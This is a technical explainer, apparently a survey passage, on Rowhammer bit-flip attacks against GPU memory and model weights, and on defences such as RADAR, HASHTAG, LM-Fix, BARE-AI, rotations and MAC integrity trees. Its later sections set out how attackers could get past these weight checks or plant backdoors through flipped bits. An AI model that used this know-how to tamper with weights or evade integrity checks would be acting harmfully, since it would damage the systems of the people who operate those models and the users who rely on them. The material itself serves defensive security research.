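| 4 | B, C, D |

If bit 1 flips, checks A, B and C fail. No other single-bit flip produces that combination, so the hardware can identify bit 1 as the error and flip it back. If a check bit flips, only its own check fails. Any single-bit flip therefore makes an odd number of checks fail.

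If bits 1 and 2 flip, the changes cancel in A and B, and only C and D fail. An even number of failures can't come from a single flip, so the hardware reports an uncorrectable error. It can't repair the word, because other pairs of flips cause the same failures. If bit 3 and check bit A flip, for example, the changes cancel in A, and again only C and D fail.

With three flips, the number of failed checks is odd again. If bits 1, 2 and 3 all flip, only check A fails, just as it would if check bit A alone had flipped. The hardware then flips check bit A, records a corrected error and passes three wrong data bits to the program. In longer codes, some odd-sized combinations of failed checks match no single bit, so some triple flips raise an alarm.

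Nvidia doesn't publish its error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues inferred from how an A6000 reacted to bit flips that each 16-byte word has one byte of check bits. Error correction takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the card by up to 10%. The inferred layout can't be a complete SECDED code, which would correct every single flip and detect every double flip. Such a code must assign each bit a different combination of an odd number of checks. Eight checks allow only 128 such combinations, but the word and its check bits total 136 bits. Either some double flips look like single ones or the real layout is different.

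### When flips become common enough to coincide

GPUThor produces far more bit flips than earlier GPU attacks. On the A6000, it produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, compared with GPUHammer's 16. On an RTX A5000, it produced 377,552 per gigabyte, about two-thirds of the 550,000 that the best attacks achieve on DDR4.

Error correction fails only when more than one flip lands in the same word. If F flips fall independently on M words, the expected number of double flips is about F²/(2M), and the expected number of triple flips is about F³/(6M²). Ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many double flips and a thousand times as many triple flips.

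The table applies these formulas to the four cards that Lin and colleagues tested by hammering four banks on each. The expected values are calculated from the flip counts, and the rest are the paper's measurements.

| Card | Flips | Double flips expected | Double flips found | Triple flips expected | Triple flips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 18,192 | 10 | 13 | 0.004 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 18,756 | 10 | 15 | 0.004 | 0 |
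| RTX A5000 | 94,389 | 265 | 306 | 0.5 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 57,247 | 49 | 53 | 0.03 | 0 |

The match is close, so the flips seem to occur almost independently. Some of the A5000's excess comes from differences between its banks. The worst bank had 31,797 flips, compared with an average of 23,597, and the number of double flips in a bank increases with the square of its flip count.

By the same arithmetic, Nvidia's original advice made sense. At GPUHammer's rate, the chance of a double flip anywhere in the A6000's 48 gigabytes is about 1 in 11,000.

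All the flips in the table occurred with error correction off. Three of the cards were in the cloud, where the provider didn't allow the researchers to turn it on, so they tested error correction only on their own A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly attributes the 387 double flips to cards with error correction on and reports a takeover of all four.

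On the A6000 with error correction on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent error, in which three bits flipped and the hardware inverted a fourth, then recorded the error as corrected. The uncorrectable errors occurred about once an hour, and each one stops every program on the card until someone resets it. If each restart takes 0.3 hours, an attacker could keep a cloud machine offline for about 5.5 hours a day.

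### Taking over a protected machine

Lin and colleagues then used these errors to corrupt page tables, as the April attacks had done without error correction. The silent error worked best because the card kept running normally. That error gave an ordinary program full control of the host computer, even with the IOMMU on.

Uncorrectable errors also worked, even though the hardware had detected them. After such an error, programs on the card keep running for about 10 milliseconds and can still use the damaged data. The attack can take control of the host in less than one millisecond, but only if the IOMMU is off. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in suitable positions. Finding them without triggering the card's repair mechanism took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

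The researchers didn't alter a model's weights on the protected card, but an attacker could do so without another bit flip, because the takeover gives write access to all of the GPU's memory.

A silent triple flip would be much harder to aim at the weights directly. Days of hammering the A6000 produced one such flip in four banks, and the attacker would have to get the right weights into that word. If the word happened to hold weights, the damage could still be serious. A 16-byte word holds eight FP16 weights, so three flips in random positions have about an 18% chance of hitting at least one top exponent bit.

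### Which memory is at risk

Lin and colleagues found no flips on seven other cards or groups of cards, including the A10, the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090, but they tested only one gigabyte on each card. The A10 has the same generation of chip as the vulnerable cards and also uses GDDR6, so these two traits together don't predict whether the attack will flip bits. The absence of flips may mean that the memory resists Rowhammer, or only that a different attack is needed to get past its defence.

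Laboratory equipment has flipped bits in HBM2 chips, a generation of HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre GPUs. But GPUThor caused no flips on the A30, the only HBM card in the tests. The team did not test the A100, a widely used data-centre GPU with HBM. They argue that triple flips would get past its error correction too, but they have not shown that an attacker can cause triple flips there. The A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, so other customers' programs keep running.

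There is even less evidence about GDDR7. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GPU Security Flaw* describes GDDR7 cards as apparently safe from the April attacks, and the GPUThor paper lists no tests on them. GDDR7 and HBM3 have additional error correction inside the memory chips, but researchers have already flipped bits in DDR5, which has it too.

Nvidia issued new guidance on 21 August 2026. According to a summary for members of OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for science, owners should combine error correction with the IOMMU and treat neither as complete protection. Nvidia also recommends using data-centre cards where security matters most, monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. A driver update can't remove the fault. The Next Web reported a release date of 15 November 2026 for the attack code.

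### Faults that nobody causes

Large data centres also get wrong results without an attacker. When the system doesn't report the error, engineers call it silent data corruption. The cause is often a defective processor that occasionally miscalculates. Error-correcting memory can't catch such a mistake, because the hardware computes the check bits from the wrong result, so they match it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of one training run on about 16,000 GPUs. Meta attributed 72 of them to faults in the GPUs' HBM3 memory and six to silent data corruption. That is one silent case every nine days, or about one per 400 years of running a single GPU. The true rate is probably higher, since the count includes only cases that someone noticed.

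### Remedies inside the memory

Better tracking of aggressor rows would prevent many flips. With refresh management, the memory controller counts activations in each bank and gives the chip extra time for protective refreshes when the count gets high. The chip still has to work out which rows need them. Per-row activation counting solves this by giving every row its own counter. When a counter reaches its limit, the chip signals the controller to wait while the chip refreshes the neighbouring rows.

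Industry standards include both methods, but adoption has been slow. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that processors with DDR5 have yet to implement refresh management. Some GDDR6X chips do use it, which Lin and colleagues suggest may be one reason they found no bit flips on cards with that memory. They also note that nobody has measured how much overhead these defences would add on GPUs.

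A stronger code that corrects two flips per word and detects three would have repaired all 306 of the A5000's double flips and detected both triple flips. It would need 17 check bits for every 16 bytes of data, nearly twice as many as SECDED. If bits flipped independently and at the same rate across all 24 gigabytes of the A5000's memory, the chance of four flips landing in the same word would be only about 7%. A MAC could detect any number of flips but couldn't repair them.

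Owners can also watch the error counters, since hammering a protected card causes a burst of corrections. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter of corrected errors largely stops after a few thousand. They also found that the mechanism that retires damaged rows responds only to uncorrectable errors, so a silent triple flip doesn't trigger it.

*DNN-Defender* (2023), by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, is a defense designed specifically for neural networks that swaps the rows holding the most vulnerable weights with other rows inside the memory chip, before an attacker can complete enough activations to flip a bit. Its designers report that targeted attacks then did no more damage than random flips. The defense requires identifying the vulnerable weights in advance, which may be difficult in a large language model because the dangerous bits that Guo and colleagues found weren't all in one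 place.

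## Checking and hardening the model itself

Better memory chips take years to reach the machines that need them. In the meantime, a model's owner can check its weights for changes, since they should stay fixed in service. A program can record a property of the weights while they are correct and later compare it with what is in memory. It can also test whether the model still behaves as it did. The right training or storage format can limit the harm from a flipped bit.

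### A two-bit sum for each group of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check 8-bit weights as the processor fetches them from DRAM. They divide each layer into groups and add up the weights in each group to get a total M. Storing every total would use too much on-chip memory, so they keep only the two bits of M that are worth 128 and 256:

S_B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2 and S_A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2.

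The correct pair of bits for each group is stored in on-chip memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. Whenever the processor loads a group, it recalculates the pair and raises an alarm if either bit differs.

These two bits are well suited to detecting the Bit-Flip Attack, which uses gradients to search for harmful bits. Li and colleagues ran the attack 100 times on ResNet-18 with 10 flips each, and 913 of the 1,000 flips hit a weight's top bit. Such a flip changes M by 128, which always changes S_B. Two top-bit flips in the same direction change M by 256, which changes S_A but not S_B.

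Two flips in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and −3. Flipping the top bit of each turns 5 into −123, a change of −128, and −3 into 125, a change of +128. The two weights still add up to 2, so the check passes.

To make this harder to exploit, the processor uses a secret 16-bit key to add some weights and subtract others. If it adds 5 and subtracts −3, the pair contributes 8 before the attack and −248 afterwards, so S_A changes. But the key also makes some flips in the same direction cancel, so on its own it only reduces the attacker's chance of escaping detection from certain to one half. Interleaving helps more, because flips in different groups can't cancel each other. It builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, at a secret spacing, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group.

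The check caught about 96% of the flips in ResNet-18. Flips below the top bit probably account for most of the misses. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes S_B only if it moves the total past a multiple of 128, which happens about half the time. For the lowest bit, the chance is 1 in 128.

Reloading a clean model takes time, so after an alarm RADAR sets every weight in the affected group to zero and continues running the model. This works because most weights are close to zero. If an attack changes a weight from 5 to −123, setting it to 0 leaves a much smaller error. But the repair also erases the undamaged weights in the group. Smaller groups reduce this loss but need more storage, as the results for ResNet-18 show. Its accuracy was 69.79% before the attack and 0.18% after 10 bit flips.

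| Weights per group | Storage for the two-bit sums | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 22 KB | 66.33% |
| 256 | about 11 KB | 64.96% |
| 512 | 5.6 KB | 60.69% |

The paper's abstract reports a recovery to above 69%, but none of these results is that high. With groups of 512, the checks added 1.83% to the running time on a simulated processor. CRC, a conventional error-detecting code, added 9.7% and needed 36.4 KB.

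Li and colleagues tested only image classifiers. At 512 weights per group, a language model with 8 billion parameters would need 3.9 megabytes to store the sums, nearly all of the on-chip memory in the edge accelerator that Naskar describes.

The tests did include attackers who know about the sums but not the key or the spacing. One such attacker added 10 flips to the usual 10 to cancel their effect on the totals. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving but stayed close to its usual level with interleaving. Another attacker avoided the top bits and needed about 30 flips instead of 10 to do comparable damage to the small ResNet-20. Storing a third bit of each total, the one worth 64, makes those flips detectable too.

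### Hashing the layers an attacker is likely to choose

Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, store a single 8-bit hash per layer, and only for the most sensitive layers. The hash h starts at a fixed value. For each weight x in turn, the program calculates

h ← T[h XOR x],

where XOR compares two bytes bit by bit and T is a table of the numbers 0 to 255 in random order. If one weight changes, h changes at that point. No two entries in T are equal, so h then stays different until the end of the layer. The hash therefore catches any change to a single weight, whichever bit flips. If several weights change, a later one can undo the difference by chance, with a probability of 1 in 256.

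To choose the layers, the program estimates how much the loss would change if a given weight's sign were reversed. It does this for each weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient and squaring the result. A layer's score is the average of its five highest estimates.

Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran the standard Bit-Flip Attack 50 times on each of six image classifiers. Hashing one to five layers of each network was enough to detect every attack. They hashed two of the 21 layers in ResNet-18 and five of the 53 in MobileNetV2. The hashes and tables took up at most 1.3 KB, and calculating them took less than 1% as long as running the network on the board's GPU. There were no false alarms, because unchanged weights always produce the same hash.

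The paper also claims that its check is at least 175 times faster than RADAR, but it compares each check's time as a percentage of the network's running time. Its processor took 20.9 seconds to run ResNet-18, over six times as long as the one simulated for RADAR, and a longer running time makes the same check time a smaller percentage.

The perfect detection rate depends on the attacker flipping at least one bit in a hashed layer. The threat model allows the attacker to know which layers are hashed, but the experiments used an attack that doesn't take this into account. Excluding those layers would be easy, because the Bit-Flip Attack already searches one layer at a time. No published test seems to have measured how many more flips the attacker would then need. Language models may require no extra flips, because Guo and colleagues found single flips that ruin Llama even outside its most vulnerable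 table of weights.

Hashing every layer would close this gap but would be slow for a large model because the steps must run one after another. At a billion bytes per second, hashing 8 billion 8-bit weights would take 8 seconds. Splitting layers into blocks would let many processors share the work but would require storing more hashes.

Even hashing every weight would not detect the attack in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (2023), which flips bits in a compiled network's program code and leaves the weights unchanged.

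### Test inputs for a model that the customer cannot inspect

A customer who runs a model on someone else's cloud service may be unable to read the weights. The provider could supply a hash, but a dishonest provider could calculate it from the original model while serving a cheaper or altered one. The customer can still send inputs and compare the answers with those from a trusted copy.

Ordinary inputs are poor at revealing changes to a model. In one test in *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), an attacker had altered a traffic-sign classifier so that it misread stop signs. Two ordinary images revealed the change only 10.6% of the time, while two of the paper's "sensitive samples" revealed it almost every time.

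A sensitive sample is an image adjusted so that the outputs react as strongly as possible to changes in the weights. He and colleagues start from a natural image and use gradient ascent to maximise

Σ (∂f_i/∂w_j)²,

summed over all outputs f_i and weights w_j, while keeping the image close to the original. An adversarial example changes the input to move the scores. A sensitive sample changes the input so that the term Dx from the earlier analysis will be large for whatever weight change D someone makes.

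They apply this only to the final layer's weights, where the sum is the squared length of the layer's input vector multiplied by a factor that depends on the class probabilities. That factor is close to zero when one class has nearly all the probability and largest when two classes are tied. The ideal sample therefore produces large inputs to the final layer and leaves the top two classes nearly tied, so a small change to the weights is enough to change the label.

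A weight has no effect on the model's output for a sample if the input to that weight is zero. He and colleagues therefore choose a set of samples that together activate as many units as possible. For a face recogniser, ten samples activated 80.5% of the 4,096 units that feed the final layer. They would not reveal a change confined to the final-layer weights fed by the other 19.5%.

When the service returned only its top label, three samples were enough to detect a backdoor in the face recogniser in every trial. A provider's compression of a CIFAR-10 network from 32 to 8 bits per weight was harder to detect. One sample was enough half the time, and five were enough 99% of the time.

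These attacks all altered many weights. He and colleagues considered changing 1% of the weights a demanding test, because the attacks known in 2018 changed about ten times as many. They tested nothing comparable to OneFlip, a later attack that needed one bit flip to plant a backdoor. The samples look natural to a person, but a dishonest provider has the model, so it could calculate each query's sensitivity and send the suspicious ones to an intact copy to avoid detection.

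*On Functional Test Generation for Deep Neural Network IPs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2019) deals with networks that companies sell without revealing the weights. The seller supplies a few test inputs with their correct outputs, encrypted so that nobody can alter them in transit. A test covers a weight if the gradient of the output with respect to that weight isn't zero.

Tests can activate every unit and still miss a changed weight. If one test activates unit A and another activates unit B, but no test activates both, a change to the weight that connects them will go unnoticed. Luo and colleagues therefore count weights instead of units. On a CIFAR-10 network, 20 well-chosen training images covered 82% of the weights, and using 10,000 images added only four percentage points. They then generated artificial images aimed at the remaining weights, and a mixture of 30 images covered 92%.

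They also made 10,000 large changes to single parameters and checked whether any test output changed.

| Number of tests | Tests chosen to cover units | Tests chosen to cover weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.2% detected | 81.0% detected |
| 20 | 58.3% detected | 87.2% detected |
| 50 | 82.8% detected | 95.7% detected |

These tests come closer to a bit flip than He and colleagues' did, but Luo and colleagues used only two small image classifiers.

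### A test prompt before each reply

An owner who controls the machine can compare the numbers inside the model, which carry far more information than a label does. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models. After the model writes a reply, but before the user sees it, the program runs a fixed test input of about 200 tokens through the model. It compares the numbers that would determine the next token with stored ones and treats any difference as a fault. The method therefore requires an undamaged model to produce exactly the same numbers every time.

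On an 8-bit floating-point version of Llama 3.2 3B, the test detected more than 97% of 500,000 random single-bit flips. Across all the models tested, the detection rate was above 94% for single flips and close to 100% for several flips at once. The test increased running time by about 1% to 7.7%.

The method can also restore the original weights without reloading the model. For each layer, the program multiplies some test inputs by the weights and stores the results, treating each weight's bits as a whole number to avoid rounding. Comparing new results with the stored ones shows which columns of the weight table contain errors. Turning the table by 90 degrees and repeating the test shows which rows contain errors, and the damaged weights lie where those rows and columns cross.

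The program then treats the stored results as equations. If one of them is 2a + 3b = 19 and the undamaged weight b is 3, the damaged weight a must have been 5. With enough stored results, the program can recover up to 50 weights per layer. The extra data takes up 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and the repair is more than 100 times faster than a full reload. *BitFlipScope* (2025) also covers locating and repairing flips in language models.

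### Counters that watch the model at work

In *BARE-AI*, Rahaman and colleagues monitor the model while it processes real inputs instead of using test inputs. Counters built into the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the mean of its outputs and the share that are close to zero. A small classifier, trained on runs with and without bit flips, labels these statistics as normal or abnormal. The design therefore needs a new accelerator chip but no change to the memory.

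If the classifier raises an alarm, the system finds the layers whose statistics have changed most. It then finds the weights in each of those layers that are unusually far from the layer's average and sets them to that average.

| Model | Flips | Attacks detected | Accuracy before | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 97.8% | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% |
| VGG-16 | 20 | 98.7% | 71.1% | 3.9% | 69.8% |
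| ViT-B | 20 | 93% | 85% | 25% | 81% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 74% | 91% | 1.25% | 9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 82% | 67.3% | 22% | 27% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 84% | 67.8% | 15% | 28% |

The repair works well on image classifiers but poorly on language models. Rahaman and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over many layers. The repair rule may also contribute, because it resets extreme weights and could erase the few that language models depend on. It also doesn't detect when a large weight's sign has been flipped, since both values are equally far from an average near zero.

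Some of the paper's results conflict. In one table, repair raises the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 damaged by 100 sign flips from 29.3% to 46.9%. In another, repair raises it from the same 29.3% to 94.1%, which is higher than the undamaged network's 93.1%. The paper also reports detecting 91.3% of single random flips but only 70% to 75% of flips in mantissa bits. Because 23 of the 32 bits in each weight are mantissa bits, the rates for the separate bit groups imply that about 79% of random flips would be detected.

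False alarms are a practical problem that hashes don't have. In the tests with one to eight random flips, the false alarm rate was 2.9% to 4.2%. If that rate applied to each input separately, there would be a false alarm every 24 to 34 inputs on average.

The hardware adds less than 3% to energy use and less than 4% to chip area. It adds about 10% to running time, or about 6% with only 20 counters. These overheads are for a tiny neural network meant to fit on the chip. The accuracy figures come from a much larger combination of classifiers running in software, so nobody yet knows how well the tiny network detects attacks.

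Rahaman and colleagues also tried attacks designed to keep the counters' readings normal, and still detected 94.3% of them on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B. They don't report how much these attacks reduced accuracy, so the detection rates may be too high because the attacks were weak. They did not test any language models this way.

### Making each flip do less harm

Storing weights as integers limits the damage bit flips can do before they are detected. It raised the number of flips needed to break ResNet-18 from one to about 13, but a single flip still broke most of the INT8 language models described earlier.

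Weight clipping narrows the range further by keeping every weight within a fixed limit during training. Suppose a layer's largest weight is 1 and a typical one is 0.05. Flipping the top bit of an INT8 weight then changes it by about 1, or 20 times the typical size. If clipping limits weights to 0.2 and the typical weight stays at 0.05, the same flip changes a weight by about 0.2, or four times the typical size.

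Networks can also be trained with faults in their weights, as Stutz and colleagues (2021) did using random or adversarial bit errors. At each step, they damaged a copy of the weights, measured the loss with that copy, and adjusted the real weights to reduce it. The network learns not to rely too heavily on any single bit. This is adversarial training applied to stored bits, and it takes a lot of computation to search for the worst flips at every step. Tahmasivand and colleagues consider it infeasible for models with billions of parameters.

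Other designs restrict each weight to two values, encourage weights to cluster during training, or recalculate small blocks of weights during inference to reduce errors. Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that all three force an attacker to flip more bits, but also make the network less accurate on ordinary images.

The number of bit flips needed to attack a defended network means little without the number needed for the same network undefended. In tests on ImageNet, the standard attack needed 25 flips on average for an undefended AlexNet and three for an undefended MobileNetV2.

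*Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) presents a method for language models that needs no training. Liu and Chen first flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of three in 10,000. The model collapsed in 26 of 500 trials. In the cases they traced, a single flip could reproduce the collapse, and the damaged weights all multiplied the same input channel. Values in that channel reached about 6, while those in the surrounding channels mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero. As the Dx term implies, the same weight change does 30 times as much damage when its input is 30 times as large.

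Their remedy is to mix the channels. If Q is a rotation, meaning a table for which QQᵀ leaves every vector unchanged, then

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The model stores QᵀW instead of W and rotates each input before multiplying. The result is the same apart from rounding, but the large value is now spread across channels. With two channels, (6, 0) becomes (4.24, 4.24). With 1,024 channels, a 6 spread evenly becomes about 0.19 in each.

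Liu and Chen gave one attacker the rotated weights and their gradients. Across eight language models, breaking the rotated model took at least as many bit flips as breaking a model with any other defence they compared, up to a limit of 100 flips. Another attacker, who knew the whole defence, tried to recreate particular single-bit failures and needed thousands of bit changes, because changing one original weight means changing many rotated ones. That number offers limited reassurance, since an attacker could look for a new failure instead of recreating an old one.

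On an Nvidia H200 GPU, the rotation made reading a prompt take 5.2–14.1% longer and generating a token take 0.5–9.8% longer. The rotation protects only the INT8 weights in the large multiplications. It leaves normalisation weights, scale factors and word embeddings exposed, including some values that Guo and colleagues' single-flip attacks could target.

*Aegis* (2023) adds small classifiers partway through an image-classification network, which label some inputs before they reach a damaged layer. An attack adapted to this defence succeeded 25.8% of the time on a CIFAR-100 network, compared with 89.8% without it.

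### Getting past the check

A check protects only the copy of the weights it reads, and only at the moment of reading. RADAR checks weights as they arrive on the chip, so the multipliers use the copy that has just passed the check. HASHTAG calculates its hashes alongside the inference, so a bit can flip after it has been hashed but before the accelerator fetches it. Half a millisecond of hammering can be enough to cause this. The next round of hashing would detect the flip, but the model may already have returned a wrong answer.

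Tahmasivand and colleagues argue that less frequent checks are also safe, because an effective flip on a GPU took about 30 hours of work per memory bank. That figure is out of date, since GPUThor produces thousands of times as many flips as the attack they considered. An attacker can also finish the slow search for weak cells before touching the model. An attacker with write access to the GPU's memory could even change the weights during a reply and restore them before the test prompt runs.

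Attackers can also target the checker. RADAR and HASHTAG keep their secrets in on-chip memory. Javaheripi and Koushanfar say the secrets would be safe even in DRAM, because Rowhammer is unlikely to hit a region smaller than 5 KB. At the rate GPUThor found on an RTX A6000 without error correction, a region that size has about a 40% chance of containing a bit that can flip. A random flip in a stored hash would cause a false alarm rather than hide an attack, but repeated false alarms could take a service offline.

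None of this stops someone who controls the operating system, because that person can switch the check off or ignore its result. Li and colleagues exclude such attackers from consideration. Rahaman and colleagues rely on trusted firmware to configure their counters and acknowledge that the protection fails if an attacker takes over that firmware.

Hashes detect backdoors more reliably than behavioural tests do. *Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes weight changes that preserve accuracy on ordinary inputs while making the network misclassify specially crafted ones. A hash can detect these changes because it depends only on the bits. RADAR's sums should also detect Roy and colleagues' backdoor, which needs 70 to 86 flips. About one random flip in four changes a two-bit sum, so the chance that none of them does is negligible.

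Rahaman and colleagues didn't test backdoors, and their counters would have little to detect until the trigger appeared. LM-Fix compares exact numbers, so it is much stricter than an accuracy test, but it can't detect changes to weights that the test prompt doesn't use. A language model's embedding table has a separate row for each token, and the model uses only the rows for tokens in its input. If the model doesn't reuse that table to produce its output, an attacker could alter the row for a rare trigger word without affecting the test. Liu and Chen cite an attack, TrojBits, that flips bits in word embeddings. Tahmasivand and colleagues assume the attacker has all of the model's weights but don't say whether the attacker knows the test prompt. No published evaluation seems to cover an attacker who has both.

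## Memory that detects any change to its contents

A processor can close the gaps left by the previous section's checks by verifying every block of data as it arrives from DRAM, in a circuit that software can't disable. The circuit detects any difference between the arriving data and what the processor last wrote to that address, however it arose. Rowhammer, a tampered memory bus and a hostile operating system all do their damage by causing such a difference, so the same circuit detects all three.

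### Building the check

The chip generates a secret key at start-up and never releases it. Processors usually move data in 64-byte blocks. Whenever the chip writes a block to DRAM, it computes an 8-byte tag, the MAC, from the block and the key, and stores the tag in DRAM too. When it reads the block back, it recomputes the tag and compares it with the stored one. SECDED error correction can treat three flipped bits as one, but with a MAC, the chance that a changed block still matches its tag is 1 in 2^64, however many bits have changed.

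A tag has to depend on a block's address as well as its data, so that it is valid in only one place. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a block and its tag to a different address, where the two would still match. Swapping two blocks of weights this way would damage a network without changing any of the values in them.

The attacker can still replay old data, by recording a block and its tag and putting both back at the same address after the processor has overwritten them. The remedy is a version number that goes up by one at every write:

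tag = MAC(key, data, address, version).

If the block is now at version 8, a tag made for version 7 fails. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the standard construction in secure processors.

The version numbers must also be stored where an attacker can't change them. A 16-gigabyte model has 250 million blocks, so at 7 bytes each the version numbers take up 1.75 gigabytes, far more than a chip can hold. If they are stored in DRAM, the attacker can restore the old block, tag and version number together, and the tag will still match.

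An integrity tree solves this. The processor groups the version numbers of eight neighbouring blocks into a node and gives the node its own tag and version number. It stores that version number in a parent node, along with those of seven other nodes. The parent also has a tag and a version number, and the pattern repeats up to a root that stays on the chip. Groups of eight are convenient because eight 56-bit version numbers and one 56-bit tag fit into a 64-byte block.

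### One write and one read

Suppose a block is at version 7 and the processor wants to overwrite it.

1. It fetches the node that holds the block's version number and verifies it, in the way described below for a read.
2. It raises the version number from 7 to 8.
3. It computes a tag from the new data, the address and the number 8, and writes the data and tag to DRAM.
4. The node has changed, so the processor raises the node's version number in the parent and computes a new tag for the node. It repeats this at each level until it reaches the root.

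To read the block later, it works in the other direction.

1. It fetches the block, its tag and the node that holds its version number.
2. To verify that node, it needs the node's own version number, so it fetches the parent. To verify the parent, it fetches the next node up, until it reaches a number stored on the chip.
3. If every node matches its tag, the processor can trust the number 8. It uses it to recompute the block's tag.
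4. If that tag matches too, the data goes to the multipliers. If not, the processor stops.

An attacker who saved the block, its tag and its node at version 7 can put all three back. The block then matches its tag, but the node fails its check because its parent now holds a higher version number for it. Restoring the old parent as well only moves the mismatch up a level. To succeed, the attacker would have to change the root, which is inside the chip.

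Processors check fewer nodes by keeping recently verified ones in a small on-chip cache. Nobody outside the chip can alter a cached node, so the processor can stop checking at the first one it reaches.

### The cost for a 16-gigabyte model

The table gives the overhead of protecting the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model, using 8-byte tags, an eight-way tree and two different block sizes.

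| | 64-byte blocks | 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tags | 250 million | 31 million |
| Memory for tags | 2 GB (12.5%) | 0.25 GB (1.6%) |
| Levels in the tree | 10 | 9 |
| Memory for the tree | 2.3 GB | 0.3 GB |
| Total extra memory | 4.3 GB (27%) | 0.5 GB (3.3%) |

The ten-level tree narrows so quickly that its sixth level has only 954 nodes. A chip that stores their version numbers, which take under 7 kilobytes, needs none of the levels above. The tree that Hua and colleagues use for comparison has four levels for 128 megabytes of memory, five for 1 gigabyte and six for 8 gigabytes. Each figure is three lower than a complete tree would need, which is consistent with a design that keeps the top of the tree on the chip.

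A processor running a neural network also reads the weights mostly in order, so it can fetch a tree node once and use it for eight blocks in a row, and the node above it for 64. On average, the tree adds 1/8 + 1/64 + … = 1/7 of a block to each block read, and the tag adds another 1/8, so memory traffic should rise by 27%. Hua and colleagues measured 29% in simulation, and making the tree two levels deeper changed the running time by less than 0.2%.

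A language model serving one user reads nearly all of its weights for every token, so memory speed usually limits how fast it replies. Moving 27% more data would cut tokens per second by about 21%. Tags without a tree would cut that rate by 11% with 64-byte blocks and by 1.5% with 512-byte blocks.

Larger blocks can increase memory traffic, because the processor can't verify part of a block and has to fetch all of it even if it needs only a few bytes. Image classifiers often read small pieces. Naskar gives 128 bytes as a typical size for one fetch of batch normalisation weights, and with 1-kilobyte blocks that fetch would require eight times as much traffic. The large weight tables in language models rarely cause this problem.

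### Why a neural network needs no tree

A general-purpose processor needs the tree because it can't predict how many times a program will write to each address, so it has to store a separate count for every block. A neural network's memory writes are far more regular, and MGX (as later papers spell it) takes advantage of this.

Weights are the simplest case because the accelerator writes them once, when it loads the model, and afterwards only reads them. They can all share one version number, which the chip keeps in a register and increases whenever it loads a new model. If an attacker puts back a block from last month's model, the check fails because the block's tag was made with a lower number. Blocks can safely share a number because each tag also depends on the block's address.

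Intermediate results change constantly, but on a fixed schedule. For each input, each layer writes its output once, and later layers read it. MGX builds the version number from the input number and the layer number. For the fifth input, the output of layer 3 gets the version (5, 3). When layer 4 reads that output, the accelerator can work out the same version from the input and layer the data should come from, without looking it up. An old result from the fourth input has a tag for (4, 3), so it fails the check.

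With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the numbers don't repeat until the chip has processed 2^56 inputs. At a million inputs per second, that would take about 2,300 years.

This works as long as the chip never reuses a version number for writes to the same address and always reads with the number from the latest write. A network that skips some calculations to save time still meets both conditions, because the version numbers don't have to be consecutive. If a layer writes partial results to memory and updates them later, MGX gives each round of writing its own number.

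MGX stores no version numbers in DRAM, so it needs no tree to protect them. It still needs tags, but each one covers a 1-kilobyte block. The 16-gigabyte model would need 125 megabytes of tags instead of 4.3 gigabytes of tags and tree. In simulations of four image classifiers, MGX increased memory traffic by 0.8% on average, which is the size of a tag divided by the size of a block.

### How the designs compare

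Several research groups have developed this idea. The main differences are where the version numbers come from and how much data each tag covers.

| Design | Source of version numbers | Data per tag | Reported slowdown | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | Counters on the accelerator | 1 KB | Under 1% | Simulation |
| GuardNN | Counters on the accelerator for writes, main processor for reads | 512 bytes | About 5% | Simulation, plus a prototype that only encrypts |
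| TNPU | Table in protected memory | 64 bytes | 22% | Simulation by a competing team |
| Seculator | Small circuit on the accelerator | One layer | Not stated, but 16% faster than TNPU | Simulation |
| SeDA | Not kept in DRAM | One layer | Under 1% | Simulation |
| 2026 co-design | Not kept in DRAM | One layer | Under 1% | Simulation |

None of these figures comes from a finished chip that checks integrity. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) comes closest, with a working prototype on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture. The prototype slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, but it only encrypted data and didn't compute integrity tags. Loading weights took at most 43 milliseconds, for a classifier with 138 million 8-bit weights. At that rate, loading 16 gigabytes would take about five seconds, once per session.

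In simulation, GuardNN with integrity checks takes 1.05 times as long to run as the original, a 5% slowdown, according to the paper's graph and comparison table. The paper's text gives the slowdown as 1.05%, which must be an error, because the same passage gives the ordinary tree's running time as 1.25 times the original. Encryption alone accounts for about 4 of the 5 percentage points.

GuardNN is designed to work even if the main processor is compromised, but it relies on that processor for the version numbers used to read intermediate results. A compromised processor could supply an old version number so that an old result passes the integrity check. GuardNN therefore keeps a hash of every command and its arguments, and signs the hash along with the output. The user can detect the substitution afterward by checking the signature, but the accelerator doesn't prevent it.

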